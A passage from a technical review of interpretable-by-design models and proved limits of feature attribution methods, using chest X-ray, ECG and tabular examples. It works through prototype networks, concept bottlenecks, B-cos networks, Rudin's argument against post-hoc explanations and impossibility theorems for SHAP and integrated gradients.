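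The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the match is perfect. Suppose ε is 0.0001 and a chest X-ray network has two prototypes for each of two classes.

| Prototype | Class | Smallest d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch | Pneumonia | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Blurred heart border | Pneumonia | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Clear lung | Normal | 2 | 0.41 |
| Sharp heart border | Normal | 1 | 0.69 |

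The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. If the weights are 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for the other, pneumonia scores 3.50 and normal scores 1.10. The softmax step converts these scores to a probability of 0.92 for pneumonia. In the bird study, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for similarity to a prototypical head and 4.392 for similarity to a prototypical wing.

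Training has three stages. In the first, the network adjusts its convolutional layers and prototypes together, with penalties that draw each image close to a prototype of its own class and push it away from those of other classes. A prototype is then a list of numbers with no corresponding picture, so the second stage replaces it with the most similar cell from the training images of its class. This ensures that the network uses the numbers behind the displayed patch. The third stage refits the last layer. Weights between a prototype and the other classes start at −0.5, and a penalty pushes them towards zero. This discourages reasoning of the form "it is normal because it does not look like pneumonia".

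The weighted sum and the step from distances to similarities are exact by construction, but the convolutional layers that produce the lists of numbers are as opaque as in any other network. A small distance means that two lists are alike, but a person may still see no likeness between the patches. Brendel and Bethge (2019) made this objection in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, where they also presented their own design.

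The picture of a prototype also depends on a choice made after the computation. Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the training image and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of its values. They use the same interpolation as Grad-CAM, and each cell depends on a wider area of the image than the rectangle may suggest. The model also keeps only the best match for each prototype, which matters in medicine because an X-ray with ten cloudy patches can get the same similarity as an X-ray with one.

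*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two. The third is an empirical question, and the answer can vary between trained networks.

Medical versions followed. *ProtoSSL* (2026) cites prototype models for chest X-rays, mammograms, tissue slides and recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

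### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts named findings from an image and then computes the diagnosis from those findings alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one to grade knee arthritis. One network converts the X-ray into ten values for findings such as bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. A second, much smaller network uses these values to predict a grade from 0 to 3.

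A simplified version with two findings might use the rule grade = 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs. If the image network returns 2.0 for narrowing and 1.5 for spurs, the grade is 1.8. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image can set its value to 0, and the grade falls to 1.2. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted findings with the ones radiologists had recorded. Correcting two findings per image lowered the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

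The grade depends only on the ten values, because the second network receives no other input. The step from image to findings is opaque. A reader cannot tell from a value of 1.5 for spurs which pixels produced it, or whether those pixels showed a spur. In the knee model, even the second step was a three-layer network, so its effect is easy to compute but hard to read from the weights. A single linear layer is easier to read, but correcting the values improved the grades less when the model used one, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

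The way the two networks are trained affects what the named values mean. In independent training, the second network learns from the radiologists' recorded findings. In sequential training, it learns from the first network's predictions. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise

error in the grade + λ × error in the findings

If λ is small, the value labelled "bone spurs" can drift away from measuring bone spurs whenever that makes the predicted grade more accurate. With λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted findings with the correct ones made the grades slightly less accurate, so the labels no longer described the values well.

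Some designers add a direct path from the image to the diagnosis because their list of findings is incomplete. The bottleneck then no longer accounts for the whole prediction, and changing a finding does not change what the direct path contributes. Even without this path, correcting a finding shows how the model's prediction would change, not what effect treatment would have. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which can help a model predict arthritis even if reducing the swelling would not affect the disease.

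### Evidence maps

Brendel and Bethge's BagNet divides an image into small overlapping patches (33 × 33 pixels in the largest version) and scores each patch separately for every class. The image's score for a class is the average of its patch scores for that class. If four patches score 6, 1, −1 and 2 for pneumonia, the image scores 2, and the first patch contributes 1.5 of that. The network computes its prediction from the same grid of patch scores that serves as the explanation.

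By construction, the patch scores average exactly to the class score, and no pixel outside a patch can affect that patch's score, because the layers never combine information over a wider area. How the network scores a patch remains opaque, but users can still learn a good deal by collecting the highest-scoring patches. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. In a hospital, the highest-scoring patches might show a metal token or a portable-scanner label.

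BagNet gains this clarity by giving up information about how the parts of an image fit together. Brendel and Bethge note that a picture of five loose wheels would give the model more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. This limitation matters for some medical signs, which depend on comparing distant parts of an image. For example, doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, and no patch of 33 × 33 pixels contains both.

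SoftCAM, which Berens (2025) presents in *Soft-CAM*, removes the limit on patch size. It takes a standard convolutional network and replaces the final layers with one that computes a score for each class in every cell of the last grid. The average of these scores is the class score. For a network that already averages its feature maps before a single scoring layer, this is a change of order. The formula for z given earlier can be rewritten as

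z = (1/49) Σᵢⱼ [ b + Σₖ w(k) · A(k,i,j) ]

and the expression in square brackets is the evidence map. Such a network always had an exact map of this kind. Grad-CAM computes the same map, apart from constants, before it sets negative totals to zero. The difference between a built-in and a post-hoc explanation is therefore very small in this case. SoftCAM does change the model if the original network ended in several dense layers, as VGG-16 does. It also allows a penalty on the map during training, which can push weak evidence towards zero and leave fewer highlighted areas.

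The average is also exact in SoftCAM, but the cells do not correspond exactly to pixels. Each cell can depend on a large part of the image, so a high value in the lower left cell may not come from the pixels directly beneath it. Brendel and Bethge limited the size of their patches to avoid this problem.

For each disease, *Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator network to produce a map of pixel changes that should make the X-ray look as though the patient did not have that disease. It then shrinks the map and passes it to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total to a probability. If an X-ray shows fluid around the lung, the map might darken the white area at the base of the lung, and the classifier would score that map rather than the X-ray. In examples from the 2024 version of *Attri-Net*,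 adding the map to the image removes strong signs of disease.

The logistic regression is exact and readable, but the generator is a deep network trained to produce maps that look realistic and lead to the correct diagnosis. It could therefore compute a diagnosis internally and produce a map to match. The map would still be the classifier's actual input, but it would not show which features of the X-ray led the generator to produce it.

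### B-cos networks

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, changed the basic operation inside every layer. An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. A B-cos unit also multiplies this sum by a factor that depends on the angle between the input x and the weights. With ŵ for the weights scaled to length 1, its output is

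(ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

If B is greater than 1, the output is close to its maximum only when the weights point in nearly the same direction as the input. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns the network has to detect, so a picture of the weights tends to look like those patterns.

For a given input, the factor is a fixed number, so each layer is equivalent to a table of weights. Multiplying the tables together gives a single weight for each pixel. The score is found by multiplying each pixel's value by its weight and adding the results.

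Suppose a network has two inputs, x = (3, 4), with B = 2, and its first layer has units with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first unit has a sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The second unit's weights point in the same direction as the input, so its cosine is 1 and its output is 5. If the final unit has weights (0, 1), its sum is 5 and its cosine is 0.94, which gives a score of 4.70. Multiplying the weights and cosines through both layers assigns 1.69 of this score to the first input and 3.01 to the second.

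These contributions add up exactly to the score, but the weights depend on the input, and the explanation does not show how. If the first input changes from 3 to 0, every angle changes too, and the score drops by 2.14 instead of 1.69. The contributions correctly break down one calculation, but they cannot be used to predict what would happen if part of the image were missing.

Böhle and colleagues explain that an ordinary network built from the common ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, also behaves like a single linear formula for each input. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the formula's terms, except for the constants that such networks add in each layer. People generally cannot make sense of those terms. The case for B-cos networks therefore rests more on leaving out the constants and aligning the weights with visible patterns than on having an exact linear formula.

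A black pixel would normally receive no credit, because zero times any weight is zero. B-cos networks avoid this by giving each pixel six values: the brightness of red, green and blue, and 1 minus each brightness. A black pixel then has three values of 1 and can receive credit. This matters for images of a collapsed lung, where the air appears dark.

Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trained B-cos networks on chest X-rays for *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, and a grid pattern covered the explanations. It came from layers that shrink the feature maps by keeping only every second position, which turns fine detail into a false regular pattern. The explanations were still faithful, because the pattern was part of the computation. Arya and colleagues removed it by changing the network to filter out the finest detail before shrinking the feature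 maps. Smoothing the explanations instead would have made them more plausible but less faithful.

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) point out in *SIC* that B-cos networks have no general explanation of how they classify, because the weights differ for every image. Their design adds one by combining B-cos layers with representative images of each class, selected from the training data. A new image's score for a class is the sum of its similarities to that class's representative images, plus a constant. The B-cos layers show which pixels in the new image and the representative image contributed to each similarity.

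### Shapelets and ECG models

*ShapeX* (2025) describes the original idea of a shapelet as a short stretch of a time series that is typical of one class. A program slides the shapelet along a recording, computes the distance between the two at each position, and keeps the smallest. Suppose (0, −2, −2) represents the start of a lowered ST segment and a recording contains the values 0, 3, 0, −1, −2, 0. The squared distances at the four possible positions are 29, 14, 1 and 5, so the smallest is 1. A classifier then computes the diagnosis from the recording's smallest distances, one for each shapelet.

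When shapelets are cut directly from real recordings and the classifier is linear, every step is exact and readable, which makes this method the closest counterpart for signals to additive models. Some versions pass the distances to a neural network instead, which makes the final step opaque. *INSHAPE* (2026) points out that the list of distances usually omits where the matches occurred and in what order. A dip just after the tall wave of a heartbeat and the same dip just before it could give the same distance, although only the later one lies in the ST segment. *INSHAPE* instead trains a model to select stretches of each recording separately and classify from those alone. The classification depends only on the selected stretches, but the trained selector does not show why it chose them.

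Prototype networks such as ProtoECGNet (2025) apply the idea behind ProtoPNet to ECG recordings. A doctor can compare a patient's trace with a stored example and see how much the similarity contributed to the prediction. As with images, the model calculates that similarity from lists of numbers produced by an opaque network.

Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-IMN*, use a deep network to generate a new linear model for every ECG. The linear model multiplies each time step by its own weight and adds up the results. The weights serve as the attribution, which Thambawita and colleagues call exact. This is true for the linear model, but the deep network has already processed the whole ECG when it generates the weights. Suppose that processing has in effect already determined a score of 4 for a recording with just two values, 2 and 1. The weights (2, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2) all produce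 that score, but each gives a different account of which parts of the signal matter. B-cos networks have less freedom, because every layer has fixed underlying weights and only the angle factor changes.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first argument against post-hoc explanations is that they "must be wrong." An explanation that captured everything a model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original, so a simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users who cannot tell which cases those are have little reason to trust it in any.

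A substitute model could match the original model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how it works. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history, which correlate with race. A substitute model based on race could imitate their outputs fairly well, and it would suggest that a person was rated as high-risk for being black even though the original model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

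According to Rudin, heat maps have a different weakness: they show where the relevant pixels are but not how the network used them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for a photograph of a husky. Readers can't see this problem when an article shows only the map for the correct class.

None of this would justify using interpretable models if they were much less accurate. Rudin calls the belief that interpretability must reduce accuracy a myth, and offers a technical reason why accurate interpretable models may be common. Many different models can usually reach nearly the best accuracy on a finite dataset, and Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes models that a simpler function can approximate well, so it may include an interpretable one.

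Rudin's examples come mostly from tables of data. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to understand the results helped the team find errors in the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

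Rudin therefore proposes a rule that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the rule so that the user would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. This is much harder to satisfy, because failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists.

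### Which premises are empirical

The claim that explanations must be wrong is true of a substitute model that tries to predict every output with a simpler formula, but it does not follow for explanations that aim to report less. For example, "Covering this region lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4" is far shorter than the network and can be true. Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that imitates the black box. This fits LIME but not Grad-CAM or integrated gradients, which use the network's own gradients. Such methods can still mislead, but showing this takes a proof or experiment for each method, because it does not follow from Rudin's definition.

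The same logic applies to built-in explanations when a network contains opaque parts. The prototypes and similarity scores that ProtoPNet displays do not describe the whole model, because they leave out the convolutional layers. Rudin is right that they take part in the actual computation, unlike a post-hoc map, so they are guaranteed to show its last steps accurately. But a patch may still have matched a prototype for a different reason than a doctor would assume.

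The Rashomon argument depends on facts about particular datasets, and Rudin hedges it with words such as "suspect" and "probably". Even an enormous set of accurate models may contain none that a person could read. If one exists, finding it can be very hard, as Rudin acknowledges for short rule lists and scoring systems. Rudin also says that what counts as interpretable depends on the field, and for images offers prototype networks as evidence that interpretability can be achieved without losing much accuracy. Anyone who doubts that a prototype network is interpretable can accept its measured accuracy and still reject that conclusion.

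Rudin writes that confounding of the kind Zech and colleagues found in X-ray networks would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even with a post-hoc explanation. Researchers can test this claim by planting a confounder and asking people to find it.

### Replies from medicine

Ghassemi and colleagues made a related case against explanations in health care in 2021. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), who respond in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, attribute two main points to them: that approximations of a model's reasoning are unlikely to help its users, and that knowing how a model reached an output does not show that the output is correct. Hatherley and colleagues note that the second point holds for every explanation, however faithful. It therefore counts equally against relying on built-in explanations. For example, a concept bottleneck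 model can show exactly how it got from "bone spurs" to "severe arthritis" even if the patient has neither condition.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations, arguing that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. They also cite experiments in which explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour or judge when to overrule it. Hatherley and colleagues add that explanations can support a doctor's decision when combined with information about how a system was designed and tested.

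The comparison with human experts is weaker than it looks. Hatherley and colleagues themselves describe a manager who cites a lack of money to reject a proposal but is really afraid of losing influence. The stated reason may be a good one, but it misleads anyone who expects the decision to change once money is available. An unfaithful heat map misleads in the same way. A doctor who sees a plausible patch over the lung would expect the score to fall if the lung were clear, and would be wrong if the network had used the metal token.

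Their argument about prediction is stronger, but it depends on the explanation being partly faithful. An explanation can help doctors foresee how the output will change with the input only if it conveys something true about the model. This fits the example of idealised models in science, which are useful because they are right about the features that matter for a given purpose. The disagreement with Rudin is then about how much an explanation gets right and whether its users know where it fails.

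A more radical reply is that doctors may not need explanations at all. Hatherley and colleagues cite Durán and Jongsma (2021) for the idea that knowing how reliable a system is can sometimes justify accepting or overriding its output. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, Watson and colleagues go further, arguing that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives patients the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque.

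Testing measures what patients care about, but its results apply only to conditions like those of the test. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues was less accurate at a third hospital than at the two that supplied its training data, so a doctor there who relied on the original results would have trusted it too much. Testing at the third hospital revealed this drop, though, and measuring it didn't require a heat map. But average accuracy doesn't help a doctor decide which individual outputs to overrule.

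Watson and colleagues' principle and Rudin's rule lead to the same choice whenever an interpretable model is as accurate as the best black box. They conflict only if the interpretable model is less accurate, and then the choice depends on how much less accurate it is and whether doctors make better decisions with its built-in explanation.

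## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

Since 2022, researchers have proved several limits on attribution methods such as integrated gradients. Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong does not cover these methods. Each proof defines what someone wants to learn from an attribution and then shows that, for some models, the attribution cannot provide it. How much a limit matters in medicine depends partly on whether the definition fits what a doctor wants to know.

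### How the output changes near the input

Suppose a model's risk score depends on a patient's heart rate. The score is 1.0 at 70 beats per minute, rises to 1.8 at 100 and falls to 1.3 at 110. For a patient at 110, with 70 as the baseline, completeness requires the heart rate's attribution to be 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3. The score is falling at 110, but a doctor might take the positive attribution to mean that a slightly faster heart rate would raise it.

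*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that no way of interpreting the attributions avoids this mistake if the attribution method is complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each, so in an additive model each feature's attribution comes from its own curve. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

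A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let f(x) = sin x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2π. Completeness leaves only one possible attribution:

f(2π) − f(0) = 0 − 0 = 0

Yet the slope at 2π is 1, so the output rises as x increases. The attribution there is also 0 for −sin x, whose output falls, and for a constant function, so the attribution alone can't distinguish these models.

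The same method works for any behaviour near the input. Whether a curve rises or falls there, we can change its shape farther away so that its output at the baseline gives any attribution we choose. The proof therefore assumes that the baseline lies mostly outside the neighbourhood of the input and that the class of models is rich enough to contain such curves, a condition neural networks easily meet.

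Someone might use a rule to decide from the attributions whether the score rises or falls near the input. If the rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model with a rising score, it must be wrong at least 80% of the time for some model with a falling score. Ignoring the attributions and answering "rises" at random in 80% of cases would give the same guarantee. The theorem also applies to spurious features, so an attribution of zero for the metal token in an X-ray does not guarantee that small changes to the token would leave the score unchanged.

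The plain gradient gives the right answer for sin x because it measures the slope directly and is not complete. Grad-CAM is not complete either, so the theorem does not apply to it, but this does not guarantee that Grad-CAM gives the right answer.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on networks trained on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing, so the problem extends beyond specially constructed models.

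Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. To find out whether the score rises with the heart rate, one can run the model at many rates close to 110 and compare the outputs. They put the number of evaluations at about 20,000, which is fewer than SHAP needed in the earlier example of 49 image regions. They found that such direct tests can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex, but each new question needs new evaluations.

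### How to change a decision

People affected by a decision may want recourse, meaning information about what they could change to get a different decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved that no attribution method can both always provide recourse and vary continuously with the input. This holds whether or not the method satisfies completeness.

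One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. The website computes a contrast score of x², where x is the average brightness of the background minus that of the person, so the background can be either darker or lighter than the person.

Suppose a user has to raise the score by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Lowering x by 2 changes the score from x² to (x − 2)², an increase of at least 1 if x is at most 0.75. By symmetry, raising x by 2 is enough if x is at least −0.75.

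| Starting value of x | Does a darker background work? | Does a lighter background work? | Attribution that provides recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.75 | Yes | No | Negative |
| From −0.75 to 0.75 | Yes | Yes | Negative or positive, but not zero |
| Above 0.75 | No | Yes | Positive |

A continuous attribution that is negative on the left and positive on the right must equal zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives the user no direction, even though moving either way would work. To always give a direction, the attribution must jump from negative to positive, so two nearly identical pictures get opposite advice.

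The conflict arises whenever moving in one direction helps in one region, moving in the opposite direction helps in another, and the two regions partly overlap. Fokkema and colleagues expect this in ordinary models such as decision trees, neural networks and even linear models with an added squared term.

Every attribution method has to give up either continuity or recourse, which means showing the user a direction that would change the score. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, is always continuous. For the function x², it gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0, where the user most needs a direction. Integrated gradients are also continuous and fail in similar cases. When Fokkema and colleagues explained one rejected picture with gradient methods, LIME and SHAP, every map was flat, and following it would not have changed the score.

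Counterfactual explanations, which present the nearest input that would get the desired output, always provide recourse, but a small change in the input can change them abruptly. For example, if the acceptable inputs are those outside a circle, the explanations for two people just to the left and right of its centre point in opposite directions.

When an explanation changes sharply after a small change to the input, it may therefore reflect a real feature of the model. Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity rather than recourse, and they suggest presenting all the directions that work, such as "make the background darker or lighter". The conflict does not arise if the acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, because the nearest acceptable input is then unique and changes continuously. Linear classifiers meet this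 condition, but few neural networks would.

The theorem matters when a doctor uses a heat map to work out what would have to look different in an X-ray for the output to change from "pneumonia" to "normal", but not when the doctor only wants to see which part of the X-ray affected the score.

### What determined a single output

The feature that determined a model's output can have a Shapley value of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features. In a medical version, a model scores X-rays based on whether they contain a cloudy patch and a portable-scanner label.

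| Cloudy patch | Scanner label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

When an X-ray has both the patch and the label, the patch alone guarantees a score of 1, so removing the label would not change the score. If the four combinations of patch and label are equally common, the average score is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only the patch is known, 1.25 when only the label is known, and 1 when both are known.

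| Order of joining | Patch adds | Label adds |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, then label | 0.25 | 0 |
| Label, then patch | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch gets a Shapley value of 0 because two effects cancel out, and the label gets 0.25. Marginal and conditional draws give the same values because the two features are independent in the data. The values correctly summarize how each feature moves the average score, but they would mislead a doctor who wants to know what this particular score depended on.

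Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, where minimal means that no feature can be left out. In the example, the only such set is the patch alone, so the patch is relevant and the label is not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that, for functions of any number of yes-or-no variables, an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The 2026 paper shows that this can also happen with continuous inputs and outputs, which medical models can have. In its example, the model's output can change only at a limited rate, and the relevant feature still gets 0 while the irrelevant one gets 0.5.

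*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to sets of features that the calculation should not count. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposes keeping Shapley values but changing what they divide. Here v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. For the X-ray, v is 1 for the patch alone and for both features together, and 0 otherwise, so the patch gets a Shapley value of 1 and the label gets 0. Under this definition, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

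These scores are hard to compute. According to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features is at least as hard to compute.

Létoffé and colleagues work around it with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the new scores. For complex models, nuSHAP looks for counterexamples only in a sample of inputs, not among all possible inputs. This makes the guarantee much weaker for images. Few X-rays in a sample share the exact brightness of several pixels with the one being explained, so a handful of pixels may appear to guarantee the output only because the sample contains no counterexample.

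In tests on 11 datasets, Létoffé and colleagues scored how closely the top features from SHAP and nuSHAP matched, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same order). The average score was 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers, 0.37 for census data on income and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They report "essentially no correlation" between the two programs, which overstates the disagreement on the simplest datasets. The disagreement shows that SHAP is wrong only if one already accepts the logical definition as the standard.

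Under that definition, a Shapley value can be misleading even in a model that anyone can read. Suppose an additive model's score rises with temperature, and a patient's temperature contributes exactly the average amount. The Shapley value for temperature is 0, which correctly means that temperature moved this patient's score neither above nor below the average. But temperature is relevant in the logical sense, since a different temperature would have changed the score, so the zero is misleading by the standard of Létoffé and colleagues. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) calls on researchers to identify the kinds of classifier for which Shapley values are provably safe, and even additive models would not qualify under this standard.

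### Rankings after retraining

An attribution can describe one trained model correctly and still be a poor guide to the next one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by overall importance, for example by the average size of their SHAP values over many patients. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
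- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it has no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients and Shapley values.)

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and free of ties if the models have the Rashomon property, which means that some good models rank two correlated features in one order and others rank them in the opposite order. Suppose one model gives a tumour's perimeter more importance than its area, and a retrained model does the reverse. A ranking without ties has to put one feature first, say the perimeter. Stability requires the same order for the retrained model, but faithfulness to that model requires the area to come first, which is a contradiction.

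It is harder to establish when the Rashomon property holds. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a trained model produces another model that is just as accurate, with the two importances swapped. The features must be about equally useful as well as correlated.

Caraker and colleagues showed this with measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours. They trained 50 models with different random seeds, using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed between models 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The average area and the average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order changed only 2% of the time. In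 data on 32,581 loans, the order of correlated features never changed, even for a pair with a correlation of 0.86.

On the tumour data, SHAP's feature rankings were less stable for neural networks than for boosted trees. Across 20 networks, 87% of feature pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons, compared with 37% for the trees. To see how much of this came from SHAP's sampling, Caraker and colleagues ran SHAP 20 times on a single network with different random samples. Only 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

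In a simulation with 25 models trained on artificial loan applications, 43.2% of rejected applicants would have been given a different main reason for their rejection depending on which model the lender used.

Caraker and colleagues then trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 as unstable if the less common order of the two appeared in more than 10% of the models. At least one pair was unstable in 52 datasets (68%), including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more. This does not mean that most rankings change substantially, because a single unstable pair was enough for a dataset to count, and datasets with more features have more pairs. The paper suggests that the true figure is higher, because 20 models can miss unstable pairs. However, it gives the survey's chance of detecting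 a pair at the 10% threshold as 60% in one place and 32% in another.

Caraker and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but the full set of 305 checked statements relies on 16 axioms, several of which are simplified descriptions of how boosted trees behave. Lean can confirm that the results follow from these axioms, but not that real trees obey them. One axiom states that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees use it, but in the models trained on the tumour data, the ratio between the two typically varied by 35% to 66% of its average. The checking also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms.

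Interpretable-by-design models have the same problem. Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to Lasso, a linear model trained with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. People usually regard Lasso as interpretable because its short list of coefficients is the whole model. When two features are nearly identical, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. It might therefore use the perimeter and ignore the area when trained on patients from one hospital, and do the opposite when trained on patients from another. Each list of coefficients would describe its own model exactly, but the two lists would differ on which feature matters.

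The result for Lasso is idealised, and Caraker and colleagues did not test it on data. They assume that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from every correlated group, however weak the correlation, but in practice it often keeps more than one when each adds information. Retraining Lasso on the same data normally gives the same coefficients, so the change would come from new patients rather than a new random seed. The general point still holds, because the proof does not depend on the method used to compute the importances.

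This is a problem for Rudin's argument from the Rashomon set. A larger set of accurate models is more likely to contain an interpretable one, but it is also more likely to contain several models whose explanations differ.

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains many models, averages each feature's importance over all of them and reports a tie when two features can't be separated. On artificial data with correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of changed orders from 16–19% to 3–4%. On the tumour data, the rate for the perimeter and the area was still 29.8% with 25 models and fell to zero with 50. The zero may reflect that there were only 50 models to average, since the paper's formula gives about 120 as the number needed.

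Averaging also changes what the ranking describes. A tie between perimeter and area is a good summary of what the data support, but the hospital uses only one of the models, and that model may rely almost entirely on the perimeter. A doctor who wants to know why this model gave a particular score needs the model's own attribution, even if retraining would change that attribution.

For images and ECGs, some of this instability is harmless. Neighbouring pixels or time steps are highly correlated, and it doesn't matter which of two neighbours ranks higher. The instability becomes serious when the correlated features mean different things, such as a cloudy lung and a portable-scanner label that usually appear together.

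### Whether the theorems describe typical models

A worst-case theorem may have little to do with the models that hospitals use. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* acknowledges that the distribution of the affected functions still needs study. The other results give more evidence about how often explanations fail. In an average-case result from Bilodeau and colleagues, the attribution has the wrong sign with a probability between 25% and 50%. For counterfactual explanations, the exact points where the advice changes abruptly can be vanishingly rare, but Fokkema and colleagues note that everyone close to such a point has a near neighbour who gets very different advice.

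In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) identify which additional facts about a model would make its explanations useful. They start with all the models that could have produced a given output and keep only those that would also have produced the given explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set of models is less complex than the original set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its models can fit random labels.

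A model's gradient at one input is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. For example, the plain gradient gives the correct slope of sin x at 2π, but the curve could turn immediately after that point. SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative if the model's slope and curvature are small, and SHAP does if the trees are shallow. A developer can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input. Stability adds information when combined with this guarantee, but not on its own.

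Günther and colleagues set a demanding standard, because an explanation can rule out many models without making the rest less complex as a group. Trained networks may also be much smoother than the proofs assume. But a doctor can rely on this smoothness only if someone has measured it, and attributions don't normally come with that measurement. The results are proved for tabular data, with images left to future work.

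Another reply is that the theorems matter much less once the task is well defined. For example, researchers often decide which features a model can do without by averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values over many cases and discarding the features with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) counts this as safe if the feature does not influence the model's output on realistic data. A small average does not guarantee safety, because SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of values, and the model's behaviour on those combinations can hide its dependence on the feature. The guarantee does hold if the average also covers artificial cases made by shuffling each feature's values separately across the dataset.

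Defining the task also helps to separate claims about the model from claims about the disease. Suppose the brightness of a lung on an X-ray is the sum of its cloudiness and the exposure of the image, and that exposure has nothing to do with pneumonia. A good model would subtract exposure from brightness to recover the cloudiness:

z = brightness − exposure

Exposure is then a suppressor variable, one that improves the prediction although it has no statistical link to the diagnosis. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods that give such variables importance, and treats this as a flaw. It is a flaw for someone looking for signs of disease, but an attribution that left exposure out would be unfaithful to what the model computed. The same ambiguity affects the model's built-in explanation, since its coefficient of −1 for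 exposure is exact but does not show that exposure is linked to pneumonia.

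## Checks on trained models: removing inputs and randomising weights

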